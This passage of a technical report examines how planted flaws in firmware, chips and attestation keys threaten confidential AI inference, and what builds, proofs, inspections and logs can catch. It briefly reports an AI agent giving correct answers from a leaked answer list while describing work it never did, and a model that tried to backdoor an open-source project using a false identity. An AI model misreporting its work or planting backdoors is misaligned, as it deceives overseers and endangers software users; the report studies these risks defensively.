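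SRE-Bench tests how well a model understands a program, so its scores don't measure how much backdoor detection has improved since February. AI companies have released stronger models since August, so both sets of scores are probably lower than the best models can now achieve.

An agent's report can also be wrong in ways that are hard to spot. Quarkslab, a security company, asked agents running on Claude models to recover hidden text from protected programs. In one run, the agent found an answer list that the researchers had accidentally left in its workspace. It gave the right answers but described a decryption it had never performed. In another run, a file name misled the agent into looking for instructions for an unrelated processor from the 1990s. The reports sounded equally confident whether they were right or wrong. An attacker could therefore mislead an AI reviewer by putting deceptive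 names and hints into firmware.

A buyer can check a reported flaw by trying to activate it, but a report that the firmware is clean is much harder to check. One way to judge such a report is to plant test flaws in copies of the firmware and count how many the same agent finds.

### Does faster bug-finding make planting more attractive?

AI is already good at finding accidental flaws when it has the source code. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how an Anthropic engineer had Claude Opus 5.5 write a formal model of one of the company's software tools. A couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of fixes. In a larger project, described below, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

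Planting flaws becomes more attractive if vendors quickly remove the accidental ones that attackers rely on. A planted flaw with a well-protected trigger may then be the best way to regain access. AI could also make planting easier, because agents could maintain many false identities at once, like the one behind the XZ Utils attack. *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the model spent 34 hours on the attempt and used a false second identity when challenged.

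On the other hand, attackers can use the same AI to find accidental flaws. While such flaws remain plentiful, attackers have less reason to risk breaking into a vendor. AI review also makes a planted flaw more likely to be found, especially if the attacker disguised it as an ordinary memory error.

AI's effect on planted flaws probably depends on the product. Anyone can have AI review each change to an open-source hypervisor, so planting a flaw there is becoming riskier. An HSM vendor can use AI to remove accidental flaws from its closed firmware, but outsiders have only compiled code, which AI analyzes less well, or no code at all. Attackers then have fewer accidental flaws to exploit, while outsiders are little better at finding planted ones, so closed firmware becomes a relatively more attractive place to plant a flaw. This is a prediction from attackers' incentives, and too few cases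 are known to test it.

### Reproducible builds

A reproducible build lets anyone with the source check that the shipped program comes from it. Ordinary builds often fail this check for harmless reasons, such as including the compilation time in the program.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how several parties can check that the published program that runs inside the TEE matches its source. One party builds the program and publishes it. The others build it from the same source, compare their results with the published file, and discard their own copies. Every stage of the build has to be reproducible. The stages are usually compiling the program, assembling it with its supporting files into a container image, and packaging that image for the TEE. If the build isn't reproducible, an analyst can look for differences with a comparison tool such as BinDiff, but then has to judge whether each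 one is harmless.

With reproducible builds, honest builders who use the same source code and build process produce identical files. If malware on the vendor's build server adds code during compilation, as at SolarWinds, the vendor's file will differ from everyone else's. But if an attacker has changed the source itself, every builder's file will contain the planted flaw, and the hashes will match. Reproducible builds therefore complement Lily, which looks for suspicious changes in the source.

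The hashes also match if every builder uses the same malicious compiler, because B is then compromised. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that builders must vet their tools. They cite a 2016 demonstration involving Intel's SGX, where build tools came from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them. Ready-made libraries and container images carry the same risk. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty image and adding only the files the program needs.

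Outsiders can't rebuild closed HSM firmware. The vendor could let an independent laboratory rebuild it and publish the hash, which would expose an attack on the vendor's build server. Buyers would then have to trust the laboratory and would still need a way to confirm that their device runs the firmware with that hash.

### What a proof can rule out

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a certain property for every possible input. Making the trigger rare doesn't help an attacker, because the proof has to cover that input too. If the planted flaw violates the property, no valid proof exists, even if the code stores only a hash of the trigger.

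Until recently, formal verification was too expensive for almost everyone, as Smith (2026) notes in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presented proofs for 123 open-source libraries, written by Claude in a project with the verification company Theorem. Claude turned existing fuzzing tests into precise statements and proved them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs guarantee that each of 239 test programs exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could try them all.

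A proof of this kind rules out a planted memory error in the code it covers. It doesn't rule out a hidden master password, because a program that wrongly lets an attacker in can still exit normally. Ruling out the password requires proving a stronger property, for example that the program grants access only to users with a valid account and the correct password. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved one such stronger property, that the Linux kernel's code for the compression format zlib follows the published standard. Standard ciphers and signature checks also have precise published definitions, so these parts of HSM firmware would be good candidates for similar proofs.

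A small program called a proof checker verifies each step of a proof, so it doesn't matter who wrote it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that AI is well suited to writing proofs because the checker, which has itself been verified, rejects any invalid proof. An HSM vendor could therefore supply a proof with its firmware, which buyers could check without having to trust the vendor's reasoning.

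They would still have to examine exactly what the vendor had proved. Tolmach and Klaus emphasise that a checked proof applies only to its specification (the formal statement of what the program should do) and its model of the system. They write that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is choosing the right specification and assumptions. An insider whose planted flaw would make the proof fail might instead add an exception to the specification.

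AWS has verified the Nitro Isolation Engine, a part of its hypervisor. Saidi explains in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that this small component controls all access to the virtual machines' memory, processor registers and devices. The rest of the hypervisor has to go through it and can't read customers' data directly. A planted flaw elsewhere in the hypervisor would therefore do much less damage than on AWS's earlier systems, as long as the engine works correctly.

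AWS has proved that the engine does what its specification requires, without memory errors or other failures while running, and that it keeps virtual machines' private data confidential and unaltered. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, describes the confidentiality proof, which has roughly this form:

if s ≈ t, then step(s, a) ≈ step(t, a)

Here s and t are two states of the machine that look identical to an attacker's virtual machine but contain different secrets in the victim's. a is any operation the proof covers, and step gives the state that follows it. If the two states still look identical after every operation, nothing the attacker sees can depend on the victim's secrets. The proof makes an exception for information the victim's virtual machine is allowed to release. The models and proofs ran to about 260,000 lines in December 2025, and slides from AWS (2026) list the proof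 as 330,000 lines.

The proofs rest on several assumptions, including, according to Saidi, that the hardware and the compiler for Rust, the engine's programming language, are correct. A flaw planted in either could break isolation even if the proof about the source code was valid. The proofs cover the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and AWS plans to extend them to the engine's other major security-relevant components. None of the properties Saidi lists concerns the attestation documents that a KMS relies on, so a hypervisor that forged them could still obtain keys.

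The engine is available on servers with AWS's Graviton5 processors, but many of the company's other servers use Intel or AMD chips. Customers also can't check the proofs yet. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs, which would make a weak specification much harder to hide. Inspectors would still need evidence that AWS's servers run the code they inspected.

A proof about an HSM's key generator would have a similar limit. It could show that the firmware uses all 256 bits from its noise source and doesn't replace any with constants. But no proof about the firmware can establish that those bits are unpredictable, because that depends on the physical circuit that produces them.

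## How can a buyer check hardware before putting it to work?

Proofs about firmware assume that nobody has altered the hardware it runs on. When a server arrives, the buyer can test that assumption by comparing the machine with a record of what it should be. The usual checks use different records, so each misses some alterations that another might catch.

| Check | What the buyer compares | What it can catch | What it misses |
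| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seals and tamper switches | The case on arrival with its state at dispatch | Someone opening the case in transit | Changes made before sealing; openings that leave no trace |
| Serial numbers and signed component lists | The parts the machine reports with a list signed at the factory | Swapped parts that report a different identity | Added parts that report nothing; parts with a copied identity |
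| Firmware readback | The stored firmware with the vendor's published version | Firmware changed after release | A flaw in the vendor's own release |
| Board imaging | Photographs or X-rays with the design or a trusted board | Added or misplaced parts and wires | Changes inside chips; changes that the trusted board shares |
| Destructive chip analysis | Microscope images of one chip with its design files | Added or replaced circuits in that chip | Changes in chips that nobody sampled; flaws in the design itself |

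### Apple's checks from factory to data centre

Apple combines several of these checks for Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the service that runs its larger AI models for users of iPhones, iPads and Macs. Most public information about these checks comes from Apple. Its *Private Cloud Compute* says the design takes into account a sophisticated attacker who obtains a server in the supply chain and defeats some of its hardware protections.

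At the factory, Apple inventories each server's components and takes high-resolution images of them, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. If the switch later indicates that the server hasn't been opened, the images should still match what is inside. An implant fitted before the imaging could appear in the images, but someone would have to recognise it.

When servers arrive at Apple's data centres, Apple checks them again before putting them into service. Several teams cross-check data from independent sources, so an insider who falsified one record would risk a mismatch with another team's data. An outside observer monitors the process. If a server passes, Apple issues a certificate for its keys, which depend on a secret inside the chip's security processor. Users' devices won't send data to a server without a valid certificate.

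The accounting firm EY (2026) audited this process for the year to 30 April 2026. Its report includes Apple's description of the session where staff issue the certificates. Members of three separate Apple teams must take part. They first confirm that they have an approved version of the checking software, which may then process thousands of servers. The software collects measurements of each server's running code and compares them with the values in Apple's public log. Each server must pass five validation checks before it gets a certificate. The process is meant to confirm, among other things, that the server arrived exactly as it left the factory. Staff can also repeat a single check by hand, without the software.

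Offline HSMs sign the certificates, and the software checks that the HSMs have signed no others outside these sessions. So Apple's protection against altered servers depends on HSMs. If a planted flaw leaked their signing key, an attacker could use another machine to certify altered servers, and checking the HSMs' activity would reveal nothing unusual.

EY concluded that Apple's controls were effective enough to give "reasonable assurance". This is good evidence that Apple followed its procedures, but EY did not search servers for implants or assess physical security at the three outside companies that house some of the equipment. EY says that only Apple, members of Apple's security research device programme and Apple's business customers may rely on the report.

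Apple expects that a small, sophisticated attack might still escape detection, so it limits what one altered server can reveal. A user's device encrypts each request for only a few servers. The system that picks those servers doesn't have the user's identity, and an outside company's relay hides the device's network address. An attacker with one altered server could therefore read only a small share of requests and couldn't steer a chosen person's requests to it. These limits do less to protect the model's weights, which one server may hold in full. PCC also uses servers in Google's cloud, and Apple keeps a ledger of approved hardware for them, according to Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers*.

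### Seals, serial numbers and signed component lists

Most buyers don't control the factory, so they start with the seals and labels on the box. These are easy to check, but an intact seal is weak evidence against tampering. In the alleged Supermicro smuggling scheme, people used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers to fake servers. A tamper switch is harder to get around because the machine records being opened, though accidental flaws in an Entrust HSM let someone open it and erase that record.

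A component list with a digital signature is harder to fake than a sticker. NIST tested such lists with Dell, HP, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel and other companies, and published the results as Special Publication 1800-34. Diamond, Grayson and colleagues (2022), in *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices*, describe three stages:

1. The manufacturer or a reseller records the machine's serial number, components, firmware and settings in a signed file. One form of this file is a platform certificate, which ties the list to a key in the machine's security chip.
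2. When the machine arrives, the buyer checks the signature and the key, then compares the list with the components that the machine now reports.
3. While the machine is in use, the buyer repeats the comparison to detect later changes.

The signature prevents anyone handling the machine in transit from editing the list unnoticed, and the key prevents them from copying a genuine list into another machine. A buyer should therefore notice if someone has swapped a drive or network card, provided the replacement reports its own serial number.

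However, the software identifies components by querying them. An implant that doesn't respond won't be listed, and a malicious part can report the serial number of the part it replaced. In the BadRAM attack, a memory module misreports its size. Modules normally store their size and serial number in the same small chip, and an attacker can change the size without changing the serial number. The altered module would then pass a comparison of serial numbers but fail a comparison of memory sizes.

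Parts with their own certified keys are much harder to impersonate. NIST's project included Seagate hard drives that could authenticate themselves this way. But even a perfect comparison only shows that the machine matches the list. If an integrator's employee fits a malicious card before someone signs the list, the list will include that card.

Diamond and colleagues warn that some of their tools were prototypes and that buyers who try them will find gaps. The project excluded changes to the operating system and any protection that a customer can't verify electronically. The NSA, which had altered equipment in transit, contributed one of the checking tools.

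### How HSM makers protect a delivery

Some HSMs can help the buyer check whether anything changed during shipping. Thales' *Secure Transport Mode* describes how the company, which makes the Luna range of HSMs, ships them in a locked state that allows only limited operations. Before an HSM leaves the factory, it calculates

V = f(R, S, N)

Here R is a random string, S is information about the HSM's state, N is a second random value, and f is the procedure that combines them into a verification string, V. Thales emails R and V to the buyer. The buyer doesn't receive N, so the HSM must keep it. On arrival, the buyer types in R, and the HSM repeats the calculation using its current state, which should produce V.

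Thales says the email and the HSM should stay apart until the buyer has both. Each string has 16 digits, so a counterfeit HSM that had to guess V would have at most about a one in 10^16 chance of being right. But an attacker who intercepted both the email and the HSM could send on a counterfeit programmed to display V.

The comparison should reveal a change to anything included in S, but it would miss an added component that leaves S unchanged, or a flaw planted before the HSM first calculated V. The HSM also does the calculation itself, so malicious firmware that had stored V could display it. The comparison therefore can't fully support Thales's claim that a match means nobody has altered the HSM.

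A mismatch may only mean that the buyer mistyped R. If the strings for a new HSM still don't match on a second try, Thales tells the buyer to leave it locked and contact support. But Thales also lets buyers unlock it anyway if they think the cause is harmless or have lost the strings. Staff in a hurry could make a habit of unlocking HSMs without a match, so a buyer needs a rule about who may approve it.

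A separate test shows whether the HSM is genuine. Thales' *Confirm the HSM's Authenticity* explains that each HSM creates a unique key during manufacture, and that Thales certifies this key, which is supposed to be impossible to extract or replace. In the test, the HSM creates a temporary key and signs it with the factory key. It also signs a string the buyer enters, as Thales' *Verifying HSM Authenticity or Key Attestation* describes, so a counterfeit can't pass by replaying an old response. The buyer's software checks the result against Thales' root certificate.

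This test would expose a counterfeit, even one that displayed the right V. It wouldn't expose a flaw planted in an HSM that Thales really made, because that HSM would have a genuine factory key. The test also doesn't currently work on HSMs that can run customers' own modules.

### Reading back the firmware

To check firmware, the buyer copies it from a component and compares the copy's hash with that of the vendor's published version. The easiest way is to request the copy from the component, but malicious firmware could return the official version instead of itself. Connecting a reader directly to the storage chip avoids this problem. This method would still miss an implant like the one Wood described, which alters the firmware on its way from the storage chip to the controller. To find that implant, someone has to inspect the board.

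Neither method helps if the vendor's own release contains a planted flaw, as Juniper's did, because the two copies will match. HSM buyers often can't read the firmware and have to rely on what the device reports.

Once a data-centre owner is satisfied with a device's firmware, they can make later changes easier to detect. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes designs for data-centre hardware, describes devices that derive their identity keys partly from measurements of their firmware. The owner can issue a certificate for such a key. If the measured firmware later changes, the device will derive a different key, which has no certificate.

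### Photographing and X-raying boards

Electronics factories use automatic cameras to find missing, misplaced or badly soldered parts. A buyer can use the same equipment to look for implants by comparing each board with its design or with a trusted board. This should reveal an extra chip or an added wire on the surface.

Harmless differences cause false alarms, since manufacturers often substitute parts from other suppliers. Suppose a board has 3,000 parts and the software wrongly flags one part in 10,000, both figures chosen for illustration. The chance that a sound board triggers at least one false alarm is

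1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^3,000 ≈ 26%

Staff would then have to examine about 2,600 of every 10,000 good boards by hand. They could make the software more tolerant, but it might miss a small implant.

Cameras can't capture what is under heat sinks or inside the board. X-rays can show buried parts and wiring, but a malicious chip may look identical to a sound one in the same type of package. If an attacker changed the board's design before manufacture, the trusted board will have the same change, so the buyer will need the original design files to find it.

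Opening a sealed server to photograph it breaks the seal, so it makes sense to take images before sealing, as Apple does, and to reopen only a sample later.

### Comparing a chip with its design

Changes inside a chip are even harder to find. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy et al., 2026) explains that detailed X-ray scans of intact chips have so far required a particle accelerator, while infrared images show less detail. It is more practical to grind or etch the chip open and photograph it with an electron microscope, but this usually destroys the chip.

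Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this method in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* on four chips from successive manufacturing generations, which are labelled by size in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for denser circuits. One group introduced changes, and another searched for them without knowing what or where they were.

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that Moos altered the design files because nobody could add circuits to finished chips. In each file, Moos changed the type of six standard cells, the small ready-made logic circuits from which designers build a chip, and replaced four others with filler. To the searchers, it looked as though the factory had replaced six cells and added four.

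The searchers removed silicon from the back of each chip, took several thousand images of the exposed cells, and aligned the images with the design file. Software then compared each cell with a reference image of the cell type specified in the file, and checked for working cells where the file showed filler.

| Chip generation | Cells examined | Changes found | False alarms | Microscope time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
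| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes. It also raised 517 false alarms, about one for every 6,600 cells, which is few enough for people to check by eye. Dust or debris caused 161 of them. All three missed changes were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip, where the images were poorer. Ruhr University Bochum says a clean room and a microscope made for chips should improve the results.

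These chips were tiny compared with an AI accelerator. The team photographed just under one square millimetre of the 28 nm chip in 36 hours. At that speed, one microscope would need more than three years for an accelerator chip of 800 square millimetres, which is close to the largest size that chip-making machines normally print in one exposure. Current accelerators also have much finer circuits. Using several microscopes or a faster one would shorten the work, but the buyer would still learn about only one chip. As the earlier sampling calculation showed, a small sample will probably miss an attack on a few machines.

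A buyer without the design files can't repeat the study. Puschner and colleagues compare chips with the files that the designer sent to the factory, because the software has to know which cell belongs in each place. They had those files only because Moos had designed the chips as part of a doctorate. Chip companies normally keep such files secret. Apple could make the comparison for chips it designs itself, but a company that buys GPUs or HSMs would need the designer's help. Without that help, the buyer could compare several chips with one another, which might reveal one altered chip but not a change to the whole production run.

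### Cells that look alike

Sharper images would not solve the whole problem, because some cells with different functions look almost the same. Dorschel and colleagues studied this using Puschner's images. They compared cells by their vias, tiny vertical connections that appear as bright dots, and gave each pair a similarity score:

similarity = matching vias / all distinct vias in the two cells

If two cells have 16 distinct vias between them and 12 match, the score is 0.75. A score of 1 means the patterns are identical. The researchers built each cell type's pattern from 50 examples to reduce the effect of noise.

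The 28 nm cell library had five pairs of cells that had different functions but scored 1. The 90 nm and 40 nm libraries each had one such pair, and the closest pair in the 65 nm library scored 0.97. Most of the closest pairs were logical opposites, such as a buffer, which passes a signal unchanged, and an inverter, which reverses it. Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to grow as circuits shrink, though they had only one library from each generation.

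They also used the via patterns to search for the original changes. Their method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that Puschner's team had missed. It raised 91 false alarms on the 28 nm chip, down from 343 for replaced cells in the earlier study. It raised more than 5,000 on the 65 nm chip because the software misclassified bright spots in the images as vias.

An attacker who knew which cells looked alike could choose better replacements. Dorschel and colleagues demonstrated this on the design of a small open-source processor, which they did not manufacture. Swapping two cells in the 28 nm version, or three in the 65 nm version, made the processor treat every program as fully privileged and required no new wiring. Ordinary use could expose this flaw, since programs could reach memory that should be closed to them. A version that waited for a trigger would be harder to notice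 but would require many more swaps.

The chip's designer can prevent such swaps by leaving out cells that look identical to others. When the researchers excluded the nine cell types in the five identical pairs from their 28 nm design, the chip's area grew by only 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer look like the cell it replaced. A large buyer could ask a chip company to follow this rule.

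Other alterations don't change the shape of a cell. Becker's weakened version of Intel's random number generator differs from the original only in its dopants, the impurities that determine how a transistor behaves. Special microscope techniques can reveal dopants, but Dorschel and colleagues expect them to be costly and difficult to use across a whole chip.

Both studies also assume that the design was sound when it left the designer. If someone planted a flaw in the design files, a chip made exactly to those files will match them, so comparing the two will not reveal the flaw.

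## What can attestation prove about a component that was malicious when it shipped?

Someone who sends a prompt to a confidential inference service can't inspect the server, so the main evidence about it is the attestation report it produces. The KMS that holds the model's keys relies on the same kind of report. Before accepting a report, the KMS or the user's software can check that the signature leads back to the chip vendor's root key, that every measurement equals its reference value, and that the firmware's security version meets a chosen minimum, which keeps out old releases with known flaws.

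### Four malicious servers and one check

Suppose a KMS applies these tests to four servers that were all malicious on the day they arrived.

If someone alters a component's firmware in a warehouse after the vendor has signed it, a component that checks signatures at start-up will refuse to run it. If the component doesn't check, the platform measures the altered code and gets a hash that differs from the reference value, so the KMS withholds the key. Measurement detects the change only if the platform measures that component and the code that does the measuring is sound and runs first.

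A server running malicious firmware that the vendor signed passes attestation, because the signature is genuine and the vendor calculated the reference value from the same malicious file. Juniper's altered ScreenOS would have passed such a check for more than three years. If the malicious code is the part of the platform that measures everything else, it can also report false hashes for any program that loads after it.

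A server with an implant on its main board, or an altered circuit in one of its chips, also passes attestation, because measurements cover code and the code hasn't changed. A device on the memory connection, for example, doesn't alter any of the bytes that the platform hashes.

Suppose an attacker has a copy of a server's attestation key, which a planted flaw might have leaked or a factory employee might have kept. The attacker can write any measurements into a report and sign it, even for a machine without a TEE. The KMS will accept the report until the vendor learns of the theft and revokes the key.

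The KMS therefore turns away only the server with altered firmware.

### Identity and behaviour

A matching hash is very strong evidence that the loaded program is the approved one, but no evidence about what the program does. Asad and colleagues describe a measurement as "identity, not behavior". The processor measures a backdoored image as accurately as a sound one, so the verifier has to learn from another source which images to trust. Li (2025) accepts the same limit in *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia*, which proposes that researchers run their code in a TEE to prove that it produces their published results. The proof can't show that the code follows the method described in their paper.

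Apple's PCC had an accidental flaw of this kind. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Drinor Selmanaj received a $150,000 bounty for finding it. Belfiore's *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* (2026) says the flaw was in a check that a server performs at start-up. Selmanaj used it to write files with the highest system rights and to divert data linked to users' AI requests to his own machine. The faulty code was Apple's own, so checking that a server's measurement matched Apple's reference value could not have revealed the flaw.

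*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes a way for attestation to provide evidence about a program's behaviour. It combines two certificates, each produced inside a TEE. The first certifies that source code with a given hash produced a program with a given measurement. The second certifies that source code with that hash passed a set of automated audits, such as fuzzing, AI review or formal proofs. A verifier who finds that measurement in a server's attestation report then knows that the running program passed the audits, without seeing its source code.

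An HSM vendor could use this method to give buyers some evidence about closed firmware. But the certificate would be only as good as the audits behind it, and fuzzing would still miss a hashed trigger. Both certificates depend on the attestation key of the processor that ran the build and the audits. Imamura's prototype is a modest start that runs one security analyser on Python code inside Intel's SGX.

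### When the vendor's key fails

Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that the service provider must guarantee that the root of trust's private key has not leaked. A provider that buys its processors may be unable to guarantee this, as research on AMD's chips showed in May 2026.

Every AMD server processor with SEV-SNP contains its own secret root seed, from which it derives the key that signs attestation reports. AMD wanted a break-in to old firmware to be useless against newer firmware, so it tied the key to the firmware's version number. The processor starts from the root seed, at version 255, and hashes its way down:

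seed(v − 1) = H(seed(v))

Firmware with version 20 receives the value for 20. It can calculate the values for 19 and below by hashing further, but it can't reverse the hash to get the value for 21. An attacker who takes over version 20 therefore can't sign a report that claims version 21. AMD does this for several layers of firmware in turn, and the whole scheme depends on the root seed staying secret.

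In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the root seed from EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. Their attack used only software and assumed control of the host, which a malicious hypervisor would have. With the seed, they could forge valid attestation reports for any firmware version. Requiring the newest firmware therefore doesn't protect a model owner on a Milan server, because a forged report can show the newest version.

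Each chip has a different seed, but an attacker needs only one genuine chip if the KMS accepts every Milan processor. The KMS can refuse all Milan processors or accept only chips on a list. Shen and Qin told AMD about the first part of their work on 6 January 2026, and AMD asked them to keep it secret until 12 May. For at least four months, verifiers who relied on public warnings therefore had no reason to distrust these reports.

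Nothing suggests that anyone planted the flaws. AMD had designed this key to stay secure even if AMD's firmware was compromised, but it had published nothing about how the chip protects the seed. Outsiders had to reverse-engineer the protection to learn that it was weak, and a deliberate weakness there would have been equally hard to find.

The result applies only to Milan. Google's newest confidential AI accelerator, the TPU 8tx, runs alongside AMD processors two generations newer than Milan, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*. TechRadar thinks Google didn't use its own server processor because the company's audited software for confidential computing runs only on the x86 processors that AMD and Intel make. So even a company that designs its own processors can depend on AMD's keys.

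### Public logs of approved software

A vendor that wanted to attack one customer could sign a special version of its software for that customer alone. A public, append-only log makes this hard to do in secret, because anyone can read the log and its operator can't change or remove entries without detection.

Most of these logs are trees of hashes. Suppose a vendor has released four versions, whose log entries have the hashes h₁ to h₄. The operator combines them in pairs and then combines the results:

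h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄), R = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

The operator signs and publishes R. To prove that version 3 is in the log, the operator sends h₄ and h₁₂, and the customer's software recomputes R from them. The proof stays short as the log grows. For a million entries it takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

The same structure lets an auditor detect tampering with old entries. An auditor who saved h₁₂ when the log had only two entries can later ask for h₃₄ and check that h₁₂ and h₃₄ combine to R. If the operator had altered or deleted version 1 or 2, no value of h₃₄ would combine with the saved h₁₂ to give R.

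Apple uses a log of this kind for PCC. A user's device encrypts a request only for servers whose attested measurements match a release in the log. Apple publishes the software itself within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if an update becomes available. The published images include the bootloader and the security processor's firmware in readable form. Apple would have to log even a special version run for one person, and researchers would see the extra release, but they might have only its hash for up to 90 days.

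The log doesn't stop a vendor, or an intruder at the vendor, from giving every customer the same malicious version. That version appears as an ordinary entry, and every customer's device accepts it. But once someone finds the flaw, investigators can use the entry to see when the release appeared, and the vendor can't quietly withdraw it. For Juniper's ScreenOS, researchers had to collect dozens of versions to establish when the flawed releases appeared.

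A dishonest operator could also keep two logs and show one only to the victim. Independent witnesses can prevent this by countersigning R after checking that it extends the last version they saw, if customers' software requires the countersignatures. transparency.dev's *hardening witnesses with confidential computing* points out that misuse of a witness's own key is harder to detect, because witnesses keep no history of what they have signed. One project therefore runs witnesses on custom hardware, and another runs them in Google's cloud with confidential computing, which depends on a processor vendor's attestation.

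Much processor firmware is closed, so outsiders can't rebuild it to check a log entry. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a paper on confidential safety testing of AI models, argues that this is tolerable because every user of the hardware gets the same firmware, so a service operator can't use it to single out a victim. This argument is fair for operators but weaker for the vendor. AMD's attestation key depends on version numbers rather than a hash of the firmware. If AMD, or someone with its signing key, produced a special build with the same version number, the chip would derive the same key and the report's signature would look normal. Intel's TDX reports include a hash of the module that isolates protected virtual machines, so a log could at least cover that module.

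### Apple's design on Google Cloud

In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, on servers with Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Titan, a Google-designed security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how Apple maintains an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet to reduce the risk of supply-chain attacks. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, software attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) explains that Apple and Google also wrote an open-source host stack, the software that runs beneath the protected virtual machines.

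| Measure | Firmware altered after signing | Malicious firmware signed by the vendor | Implant that nobody measures | Copied attestation key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public software log | Supplies the reference values | Exposes a special version for one customer, but not one that everybody gets | No help | No help, since a forged report can list logged software |
| Hardware ledger | No help | No help | Helps only if the attacker swapped in a part that the ledger doesn't list | Stops reports from machines outside the fleet |
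| Two roots of trust | Gives a second measurement | Helps if one vendor's firmware lies about software that the other also measures | No help | Stops the forger, unless both keys are compromised |
| Open-source host stack | Lets outsiders compute the reference value | Lets outsiders look for the flaw, but only in the host software | No help | No help |

The ledger and the second root of trust complement each other against a copied key. An attacker who extracts a key from a second-hand server can sign convincing reports, but a verifier can reject them because that server isn't in the ledger. If the server is in the ledger, the attacker still needs a matching statement from the other vendor's chip.

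InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* concludes that compromising Intel, NVIDIA or Google alone would not break the chain of verification. Two roots of trust make it harder to falsify reports of which software is running, but an Intel processor with a planted flaw in its memory isolation could still leak prompts while both roots correctly attested the approved software. Apple says it doesn't rely on confidential computing alone against attacks from outside the protected virtual machine. For example, it keeps the attested keys in a separate virtual machine with no outside input and regularly restarts the shared inference software.

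Having two roots also protects less against Google than against other attackers, because Google designed Titan and runs the buildings. TEE.fail showed that someone with physical access to a server can extract an Intel attestation key, so a malicious group inside Google might in principle obtain both signatures. InfoQ quotes the systems architect Jonathan Sandhu asking what would happen if a government made a demand of Google that Apple would have resisted.

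PCC on Google Cloud started as a preview. Apple wrote that it would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" over the summer, but did not specify which measures were active on the first day. It planned to publish more technical detail in an updated security guide later in 2026. The June announcement is therefore stronger evidence of what Apple intended to build than of what protected the first users. For the initial release of its own service, Private AI Compute, Google had an outside auditor validate the design and left further attestation for later.

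An attestation report identifies the software but not the building it runs in, so an operator can pass on a valid report from some other machine. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by joining two roots of trust. It pairs the processor's report with one from a TPM, a security chip whose certificate comes from the cloud provider. The verifier checks that both reports contain matching measurements of the same start-up process, which ties them to one physical machine. Rezabek and colleagues proved that the design resists relayed reports even if the host's software is malicious, and built it on Intel servers in Google's cloud.

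One assumption is that a cloud provider would lose more in reputation than it could gain by tampering with its own servers. That is plausible for a large provider's management, but it doesn't cover a server that somebody altered before delivery.

### Splitting a key between two makers

The Myst prototype divided a private key among chips from different suppliers. A model owner can use the same idea for a symmetric master key by buying HSMs from two makers. Each HSM generates a random share of the master key, K₁ or K₂, and the TEE combines them:

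K = K₁ ⊕ K₂

If K₂ is random and secret, so is K, even if an attacker knows all of K₁. As in Myst, the HSMs must choose their shares without seeing each other's. Each HSM also checks the TEE's attestation document independently before releasing its share, so a planted flaw that makes one HSM accept a false document is not enough to expose K.

Suppose each of the two makers' HSMs has an independent 2% chance of being malicious (a figure invented for illustration). The chance that both are malicious is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04%, or one in 2,500. But the owner now needs the shares from both HSMs, and a malicious HSM can refuse to return its share.

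| Arrangement | Chance that malicious HSMs can expose the key | Chance that malicious HSMs can lock the owner out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One HSM | 2% | 2% |
| Two makers, both shares needed | 0.04% | 4% |
| Three makers, any two shares needed | 0.12% | 0.12% |

The arrangement in the last row uses secret sharing, in which any two of the three shares determine the key and one alone reveals nothing about it. It gives up a little secrecy for much better protection against losing the key.

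These figures change a great deal if the makers share a part. Say that both HSMs use the same security chip, which is malicious with probability 0.5% and exposes both shares if it is. The chance of exposure becomes

0.5% + 99.5% × 0.04% ≈ 0.54%

The shared chip accounts for more than nine-tenths of that risk. Adding a third maker that uses the same chip, and requiring all three shares, would lower the risk only to about 0.50%, so the owner would do better to find a maker that uses a different chip.

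Finding out what two products share can be hard. Many makers' products included Dual EC because it was in a common standard, and the competitors Crypto AG and Omnisec reportedly had the same secret owner.

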